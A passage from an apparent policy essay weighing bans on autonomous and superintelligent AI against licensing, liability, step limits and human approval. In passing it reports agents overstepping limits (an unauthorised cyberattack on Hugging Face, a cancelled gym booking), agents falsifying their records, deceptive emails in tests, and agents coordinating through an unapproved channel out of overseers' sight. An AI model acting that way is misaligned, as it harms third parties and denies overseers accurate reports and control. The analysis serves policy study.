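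But if nobody learned anything during those ten years, the ban would make those years safer and leave the risk just as high afterward. The argument for a temporary ban depends on what researchers could learn while it lasted, especially if they couldn't build the systems they wanted to understand. A permanent ban avoids this problem but gives up the benefits of autonomous AI forever.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat. This is true only if the extra time is useless, and he gives no reason to think it would be.

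The argument about irreversible loss supports the superintelligence bans and, to a lesser extent, those of Cohen and colleagues and Aguirre. On the evidence so far, it does not support banning today's agents, because the known damage in 2026 was far less serious. Sanders himself mixes irreversible loss with harm that humanity could survive. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he worries about an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Either would be mass harm, but humanity has survived both, and an AI would not need to be superintelligent to help cause one.

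### Whether a ban is easier to police than a standard

Supporters of a ban can argue that a clear prohibition on building autonomous AI would be easier to enforce than a vaguer requirement, which companies under commercial pressure will find ways to dispute. Lawyers describe this as the difference between a rule and a standard. A police officer can enforce a speed limit, which is a rule, with a radar gun, but a court may need days of evidence to decide whether somebody met the standard of driving carefully.

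This is a good argument for a limit on computing power, since an inspector can in principle count operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would perform 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Like other fixed thresholds, such a limit has flaws. It would catch a huge but harmless translation system and miss a small, dangerous hacking agent, regardless of how autonomous either one is.

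Superintelligence is not a clear legal threshold. To convict someone under the British definition, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could overcome the army or the police, and it would be better to prove this before the system had done it. The prosecutor would face the same problem as Cohen and colleagues' inspectors.

Both bills deal with this by also restricting precursors, which are abilities or activities that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. Roll Call lists an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds the abilities to avoid shutdown and carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the ban extends to owning or funding systems with such characteristics.

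These provisions could extend a bill about superintelligence to the agents of 2026. Agents in AISI's tests had already sent deceptive emails, and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. A court that read the list literally might find that the ban covered models already on the market. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder rule, under which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company that could remove them might then keep its model.

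The British draft comes closest to making autonomy itself the offence. It prohibits automated AI research, in which an AI system determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the work without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. The penalty is the same as for building a superintelligence. Two laboratories could run identical experiments with identical models, and only the one without human approval would break the law. Casar says the American bill also targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

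These lines are less clear than they look. "Material stage" is debatable, and a researcher could approve a hundred proposals without reading them. Marcus's recall has the same problem, since it is easy to check whether an agent has internet access but harder to decide whether it is open-ended. Mitchell and colleagues' table draws a clearer line, but it also includes the coding agent that asks for permission before its fix goes into a product.

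### What people would give up

The most common objection to a ban is that it would forfeit the benefits of AI, but how much would be lost depends on what is banned. Miotti says he wants to prohibit superintelligence but still allow AI for science, defence and ordinary business. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A ban on superintelligence alone would take away nothing that people have today, though it might prevent cures that only a superintelligence could find. Under ControlAI's draft, developers charged with intentional development could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind".

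The American pause would have greater and more immediate drawbacks. As The Standard describes it, the pause would stop companies from modifying advanced systems until the new department was ready. Without an exception, a company couldn't retrain a released model to stop it from breaking into websites. A recall like Marcus's would immediately take away useful agents and the time they save people.

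Other critics expect the benefits to go to a rival country. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sobel argues that a superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it, because no country could wield it as a weapon. If he is right, no country would gain by building it first. But if the first country to build it could keep control, a country that banned superintelligence by itself might lose to a rival. Both bills therefore call for international agreements.

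In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a way to keep many of the benefits. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

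Keeping several theories in play should make the system more cautious. Suppose somebody asks whether a new chemical process is safe. The system gives one theory a probability of 70 per cent, and under that theory the chance of an explosion is 1 per cent. A rival theory has a probability of 30 per cent and puts the chance of an explosion at 40 per cent. A system that relied on its favourite theory would answer 1 per cent. Scientist AI would average them:

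0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127

It would therefore report a risk of nearly 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues expect such a system's answers to become more accurate with more computing power, whereas an agent with more computing power tends to get better at exploiting flaws in its goal.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes using Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses and plan experiments, and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate was too high.

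There are two reasons to doubt that this could replace agents. The paper describes a research programme, so nobody knows whether a finished system would be as capable as an agent of similar size. Such a system would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which command was most likely to increase a company's revenue, run that command, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, so a law that permitted question-answering machines would still have to stop people from connecting them to programs that act on their answers.

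People would have strong reasons to connect them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will usually outperform systems that only give advice, partly because agents can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. People also often want an agent to act for them. Scientist AI could have told Andrew when his gym classes were, but he would have had to book them himself.

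Somebody also has to define harm for the guardrail, and that definition can leave things out just as a goal can. The consequences are usually less serious, because a guardrail that overlooks one kind of harm can still block others. But a guardrail is only useful if there is an agent to supervise, so using Scientist AI as a guardrail is an argument for allowing some supervised agents. Most of the bans on this list would permit that, but a ban on all autonomous AI would not.

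### From rising risk to prohibition

Mitchell and colleagues make the argument that applies most directly to today's agents. They compare levels of autonomy against a list of ethical values and find that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. They are most concerned about safety, because it affects human life and many of the other values. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

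The premise is probably true on the whole, though it has exceptions. A person who must approve every step may stop reading the requests, and some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. In the flash crash, for example, an automatic safeguard paused trading. Adewumi and colleagues mention a more controversial example, a paper by Riesen (2022) that makes a moral case for fully autonomous weapons if they can reliably follow the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not say whose laws these would be or how anyone would check that the weapons were reliable.

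Even where more autonomy means more risk, that alone does not justify a ban. Driving at 30 miles an hour is riskier than driving at 20, but few people would conclude that nobody should ever drive at 30. The case for a ban also depends on how the benefits change with autonomy and whether a milder rule would reduce the risk enough.

These invented figures show how the answer can change. Expected harm doubles at each level, and both columns use the same units:

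| Level of autonomy | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Here society does best at level 4, so a ban on level 5 looks sensible. If users get the benefits while strangers suffer the harm, the market won't keep users at level 4, because level 5 gives them a benefit of 24 instead of 20. The gym member who lost her place on the waiting list had no say in how much autonomy Andrew gave his agent.

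If the benefit at level 5 were 30 instead of 24, the balance would be 14, above the 12 that the ban achieves, and society would do better to allow level 5. Regulation could also be better than the ban. Suppose that monitoring and limits on access reduce the benefit at level 5 by 3 units and the expected harm from 16 to 4. The balance is then 17. But if they reduced the harm only to 14, the balance would be 7 and the ban would be better.

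Mitchell and colleagues discuss benefits as well as risks, but don't measure either in a way that would fill in such a table. The incidents of 2026 don't fill it in either, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Their argument is therefore a good reason to demand more safeguards as autonomy increases. It justifies a ban at the highest level of autonomy only if safeguards at that level would fail or cost too much.

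The argument about testing could supply that missing reason for much more capable agents. If inspectors cannot tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, a licence would be little assurance of safety. For today's agents, supporters of a ban still have to show why milder rules would not work, and some people who share their fears are not convinced. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December there were three rival proposals in Congress to set up official evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

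## The case for regulating autonomous AI instead

Many opponents of a ban are as worried about AI agents as its supporters are, but disagree with them about where the danger comes from. They think it depends on what an agent can access, how much is at stake, and how long it works before anybody checks on it. The same model might sort someone's photographs or have the password to their savings account, and a rule strict enough for the second job would be far too strict for the first.

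Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,600, roughly the rate at which GPT-6 Astra set off serious warnings in Socket's simulation. If its user caps its spending at $500, the expected loss is at most about 31 cents a task. If it can empty an account holding $200,000, the expected loss could be as high as $125 a task. The cap makes the maximum expected loss 400 times smaller, and it requires no change to the agent.

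This is why the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents' credentials and to give each agent only the access its job requires. But limits on access protect people only if the agent cannot bypass them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details that other people had left exposed, so rules about permissions depend on ordinary computer security, which failed repeatedly in 2026.

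### What a ban would cost

The best measurements of agents' benefits come from programming. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar found that companies using the programming tool Cursor merged 39 per cent more code changes into their products after its agent became the default. Merged changes are only a proxy for useful software, though, and the results of controlled trials have been less favourable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. In a repeat trial, returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR reported in February 2026 that some programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger.

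Supporters expect much more than faster programming. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and manage subscriptions, which would give ordinary people the kind of help the rich get from lawyers and personal assistants. Nobody has measured these predicted benefits yet.

Another argument is that careful developers would obey a ban while careless ones would not. Something similar has happened on the web, where site owners have long used a posted file to ask automated programs to keep out. Most programs that collect data respect it, but some early AI agents ignored it and disguised themselves. A site that blocks every agent it can identify shuts out those that identify themselves but still lets in those that pass for human visitors.

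This argument is limited, because a developer who would ignore a ban would probably ignore a licensing requirement too. It favours regulation only to the extent that people have less reason to want illegal agents when legal ones are available. It is also weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which far fewer developers could try to build.

### Counting steps

Regulators could limit how many actions an agent takes before a person has to step in. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes adding this limit to rules based on the computing power used in training, such as those in the EU AI Act. He points out that an agent can gain much of its ability after training, by searching through possible plans while it works.

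The developer would first list every action the agent may take, such as searching the web or calling another program, and leave out anything dangerous in itself. Combinations of the listed actions could still be dangerous. If there is enough evidence that sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk, whatever the circumstances, the agent may take *T* actions in a row before it must consult a person. The developer would submit the list, the limit and the evidence to a regulator, who would decide whether the agent could be deployed. The count could leave out actions with no real effect on the outside world, so the agent could reason for any length of time.

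The town with roads and water shows the main weakness of this idea. Each of the first three units the council's agent moved to roads left the town better off, so a regulator who had seen only those moves would have had no warning about the later ones. Nor could a regulator test every sequence of actions, because an agent with 20 permitted actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten. The regulator would have to judge from a sample, which could easily miss a rare disaster.

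Agents that work together are harder to limit. Osogami would count their actions jointly and, if nobody coordinates them, have them report to one another. He has no solution for agents that combine by accident. The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated deliberately, through a channel the company had not approved. Osogami also suggests that an agent could keep its own count and shut itself down at the limit. Since METR found agents falsifying their records, a regulator would be wise to have somebody else keep the count.

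Osogami admits that his rule would slow the spread of autonomous agents, and says that he intends it to.

### Turning down an agent's agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting a system's agency, the disposition behind its actions. They divide agency into how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They treat all three as separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could in principle have little agency.

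Their method relies on the numbers that pass through a neural network as it works. To measure persistence, for example, researchers would record these numbers in situations that involve more or less of it and find the direction in which the numbers differ. How far the numbers lie along that direction gives a reading of persistence. Adding to or subtracting from the numbers along that direction should then make the model more or less persistent. Like a thermostat, a controller would keep adjusting the numbers until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1.

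Earlier researchers used this technique to change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that it would also work for agency, but acknowledge that this needs testing. If it did work, regulators could set different ceilings on agency for different industries and an absolute maximum for everyone, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher agency readings.

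An agent would find it harder to fake a reading taken inside the network than to behave well during a test. But the reading is still only a proxy for behaviour, and a developer who has to get it below a legal limit may find a way to lower it without changing the behaviour much. The right settings are also unclear. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might need high persistence to be reliable. But high persistence may also be dangerous, since OpenAI had trained one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent.

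### Lending an agent one's own rights

Pattison and colleagues instead start by asking on whose authority the agent is acting. They argue that a person who is entitled to use an online service should normally be able to let an agent use it for her. The agent would carry a credential showing that she had authorised it. This credential would be based on existing standards for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The service could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that would work.

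The proposed duties of loyalty, care and obedience come from the law that governs people who act for others, such as brokers. An agent acting within its authority would also be bound by the limits on its user. Those limits would supply some of the conditions that a narrow mandate leaves out. Andrew never told his agent to leave other people's gym bookings alone, but he had no right to cancel them himself, so he couldn't give his agent that right.

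Senator Mark Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would turn part of this into American law. An agent must not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, or cause the user any reasonably foreseeable harm. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of what it does. No contract could waive these duties. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which could revoke their registration. In setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

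The draft also bars agents from having more access than their users. But it covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers, which leaves out Andrew's gym. Most of the duties protect the user, so they would do little for the stranger who lost her place on the waiting list. The bill also covers agents that consumers use, not those a company is still testing, although the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

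Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would restrain agents, but it would also require large platforms to let them in. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that this might give attackers more ways into those platforms. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that some of what the bill requires does not exist yet, including a reliable way for agents to determine what a particular consumer wants.

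American banks faced this problem that October. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate* relays an Axios report that agents were logging in with customers' passwords, and that banks struggled to tell whether customers had authorised what the agents did. JPMorgan Chase announced a ban on outside agents. A credential would serve customers who want to use an agent better than a ban, because the bank could recognise the agent and cut it off. It would show that the customer had authorised the agent, but not that she wanted a particular transfer.

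### Licences and liability

A regulator can intervene before harm happens, by requiring a licence, or afterwards, by making somebody pay. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act takes the first approach. It would require developers to test their most advanced models in a secure environment before deploying them (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Like any licence based on testing, it would face Cohen and colleagues' objection that tests of very capable agents are either dangerous or uninformative.

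It could also come too late, since a company may use an agent for months before releasing it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers be able to detect agents misusing the company's own computers. It sets the deadline at the point where doing without AI agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It also proposes that developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, even if they have not released the system involved.

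Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay if those fail. With agents, it is often unclear who should pay. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. She can say she never wanted it, the company can say the agent followed her request, and the hotel has done nothing wrong. Warner's bill does not settle who should pay in such cases.

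The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, come closer to an answer for physical harm. They cover software and treat a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that injured somebody while following its instructions exactly could therefore be defective. The rules would not help with the hotel bill, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

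Liability also works less well as the possible harm grows. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an AI company could compensate one customer whose account an agent had emptied but would go bankrupt if agents emptied millions of accounts. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on preventing the harm, even though prevention would be worth up to $500 million to society.

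Compulsory insurance, which Boddy and Joseph favour, would narrow this gap if insurers charged more for riskier agents. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Neither remedy works for a catastrophe that no insurers or courts survive.

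### What the law requires so far

Few of the laws and bills that affect agents were written with agents in mind.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Which agents it reaches | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight duty | Law, but not yet in effect | Those used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
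| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those built on the most advanced models, including models used only inside the company | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| AI AGENT Act | In a Senate committee | Those that consumers use on very large platforms | Registration, duties to the user and records |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House | Those whose developers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports |
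| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 | Those that organisations deploy | Limits on access and human approval at important points |

Whether the EU requires human oversight depends on what a system is for. A fairly simple program that ranks job applicants needs it, but an agent that books gym classes does not, even if it can use the internet freely. This fits the principle that rules should be stricter when the stakes are higher, as long as the agent does only its assigned task. The Medicare agent's task was to look up public spending figures, which nobody would have classed as high-risk.

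California's law covers more of what happens inside laboratories. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether this exemption covers the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their honesty.

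In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it claims. An auditor who depends on the company for income may not check carefully, so Warner's draft would bar the FTC from recognising any certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. The rule would still allow a body to get 45 per cent of its revenue from one company.

California and Illinois have passed audit laws, but their future depends partly on Congress. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Like the superintelligence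 bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI AGENT Act will lapse in January if nobody reintroduces them. In Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lawyers see support in both parties for safety rules on advanced models, but think divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Those who want few rules or none

Some people oppose both a ban and most of these rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. If he is right about the benefits, every delay will cause such deaths, but he gives little weight to the possibility that AI might also kill people.

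The Trump administration has come close to the same position. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the administration called Biden's requirements barriers to innovation and largely dismantled them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In his March 2026 plan for Congress, he did accept a national standard, provided it was "minimally burdensome". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC then proposed a policy under which some federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC lacks the authority to do this.

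The industry mainly objects to having to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned at a debate that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states with difficult rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

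Even if the estimate is right, it is a reason to have one set of rules rather than many, and Schruers himself asked for a consistent national standard. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The administration also argues that rules would hand the lead to China. Warner thinks the United States can have both rules and the lead, a case he made in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). It is harder to dismiss rules as an attack on the industry now that some of its leaders want them. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would welcome safety requirements for advanced AI. (Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals can, so his support isn't purely a sacrifice.)

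### People who approve everything

Most of these rules rely on a person to say no. Osogami's agent stops and consults somebody, and the EU's overseer can press a stop button. If people approve whatever the machine proposes, these rules slow it down but add very little safety. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a ban on AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues pointed out the following year that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

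The problem is older than AI agents. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that assigned people to supervise government algorithms. He concluded from research on such supervision that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty algorithms look respectable and shifting the blame onto their operators.

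Error rates in Michigan's unemployment system give a rough idea of how much human involvement helps. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that a state review had found that 85 per cent of the fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a person had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but people seem to have caught many of the errors and missed many others.

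Users often let today's agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share was more than 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

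Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, whose mistakes are usually easy to undo, but it is much less suitable for bank transfers, which are harder to reverse.

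Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since it would be the right rate if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. It matters more how many of the harmful requests users refuse, which an overall approval rate doesn't measure. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who approved every harmful request and one who refused them all would have almost the same approval rate.

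Regulators know about this problem. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine. It also requires those who use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. Singapore's framework also warns about over-reliance and recommends saving human approval for important checkpoints, such as before actions that are hard to reverse.

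Green would probably find the EU's approach inadequate, because people can know about a bias and still be affected by it. He wanted government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight would work before they relied on it. A regulator could ask companies that supply agents for the same evidence. It could test the oversight by mixing fake harmful requests in with real ones and counting how many of the fake ones people refuse. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, using fake images of weapons.

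Anthropic's data offer some support for Singapore's approach. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through its service for developers appeared irreversible, though Anthropic used Claude to classify them. If 1,200 agents each took one action a minute, asking people about every action would produce 1,200 requests a minute. Asking only about irreversible actions would produce about ten, which a few attentive people might be able to read.

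But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. They would probably not have included cancelling a place on a gym's waiting list, and Andrew's agent removed the stranger before it found that it could not put her back.

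## Whether a ban could be defined and enforced

Requiring people to approve an agent's irreversible actions means listing those actions. To ban autonomous AI, a government would have to define autonomy clearly enough for a court to apply the definition, and then catch the people who break the law. Opponents of a ban often say that neither is possible. They are mostly right about defining autonomy in general, but lawmakers could still name particular things that a machine must not do alone. A ban on training leading models would be easier to enforce than a ban on having copies of them, because training is hard to hide and copies are not.

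### Four lines and five machines

A good definition of autonomous AI would distinguish between a thermostat, a trading algorithm like the one in the flash crash, a self-driving taxi, a coding agent that a programmer leaves running overnight, and a swarm of agents that assign one another work. Nobody wants to ban thermostats, but people who want to ban today's agents are worried about the coding agent and the swarm.

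The simplest definition of autonomous AI covers any system that acts without a person approving each action. All five machines meet it, since even a thermostat turns on the boiler without anyone's approval. Lawmakers could exempt thermostats, lifts and pacemakers, but what the ban covered would soon depend more on the list of exemptions than on the definition. A company could also avoid the ban by paying someone to approve every action without reviewing it.

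Lawmakers could instead limit how long a machine may act before a person checks on it. A one-hour limit would ban the thermostat, which runs all winter, but allow the selling program in the flash crash, which finished in about 20 minutes. The taxi would be legal if the clock restarted with each passenger. The coding agent would exceed the limit an hour after the programmer went to bed. A swarm of 1,000 agents, each working for half an hour, could do 500 hours of work without any of them reaching the limit, unless the law added their time together, as Osogami would add their steps.

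Generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, works better. The thermostat, the trading algorithm and the taxi each do one job, while a coding agent can do nearly anything a computer can by writing a program. But this definition also covers a chatbot that only answers questions, if it can answer them on any subject, and it misses an agent that is good only at breaking into computers.

A limit on capability would permit the thermostat and the trading algorithm. The taxi might drive better than almost anyone, so whether it was allowed would depend on which tests the law used. The limit would forbid a very capable model that acts only when asked, but permit a group of weaker models that achieve more together than any could alone.

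| Definition | Thermostat | Trading algorithm | Self-driving taxi | Overnight coding agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval for each action | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Acts for more than an hour unchecked | Banned | Allowed | Depends on when the clock restarts | Banned | Depends on whether the agents share a clock |
| Can do many kinds of task | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
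| Exceeds a set level of capability | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the test | Depends on the model | Allowed if each model is below the level |

A law could combine these definitions, as Aguirre's proposal does. A ban on general systems that work for more than an hour without approval would cover the coding agent but exempt the thermostat, the trading algorithm and the taxi. It would cover the swarm only if the law added the agents' working time together. But the definition would not depend on what an agent can access, so the ban would treat a coding agent on a sealed-off computer the same as one with the passwords to a hospital's network.

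Autonomy also depends on how people use the software, so an inspector who examined only the coding agent's program could not tell whether anyone was approving its steps. Even the company may not know what it is running. In early June 2026, OpenAI could probably have told an inspector in good faith that it had no swarm, even though its agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

Boddy and Joseph would avoid this problem by measuring agency inside the network and setting a ceiling on it, much as governments set thresholds for nuclear material. But the thermostat would score high on all three of their measures, because it never changes its own target temperature, runs without human help and keeps working toward the target. Their method excludes the thermostat only because it applies to language models, so a law based on it would still need another definition of which machines it covers.

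### The definition that diplomats agreed on

Diplomats have discussed a narrower problem, lethal autonomous weapons, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

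Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without human intervention. Some of them do not use AI. A drone falls outside this description if its operator chooses the target and decides to fire, even if it can fly itself, avoid trees and return to base without anyone's permission. Human approval therefore matters only for selecting and engaging targets.

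Lawmakers could treat AI agents in the same way, requiring a person to decide whenever an agent moves money, changes somebody else's records or starts another agent, and leaving the rest of its work alone. This would permit the thermostat, and the coding agent would need a person's decision only if it tried to do one of these things overnight. An agent might still do harm through an action that lawmakers had not listed.

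Most governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons would prohibit some and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

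These ideas are popular at the United Nations. In 2023, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution mainly asked for governments' views and a report. In October 2026, 163 states supported a more demanding resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

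Support is weaker among the countries with the most to give up. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that a 2025 resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine countries believed to have nuclear weapons voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

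The weapons convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a majority cannot decide anything alone. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended on 21 November without a binding agreement.

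The conference gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the UN secretary-general had wanted countries to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said they had missed an opportunity. The result shows that a few powerful countries did not want to commit themselves, not that a ban on autonomous machines is impossible to define. Most of the world had agreed on a definition two months earlier.

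InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think countries should prepare to negotiate elsewhere if the talks stay stuck. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they want mines to defend themselves against Russia. A treaty among willing countries can be strict, but it binds those that least need restraining, and even they may leave if they decide the weapon is useful.

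Enforcing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard too. According to Anews, public information does not always show how far a person was involved in an attack. The same drone might have an operator one day and choose its own targets the next. Autonomous weapons closely resemble AI agents in this respect. Both are also very useful to the people who would have to give them up.

### Anthrax and edited embryos

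The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It defines these weapons largely by purpose, allowing germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. A flask of anthrax may therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory with the same equipment.

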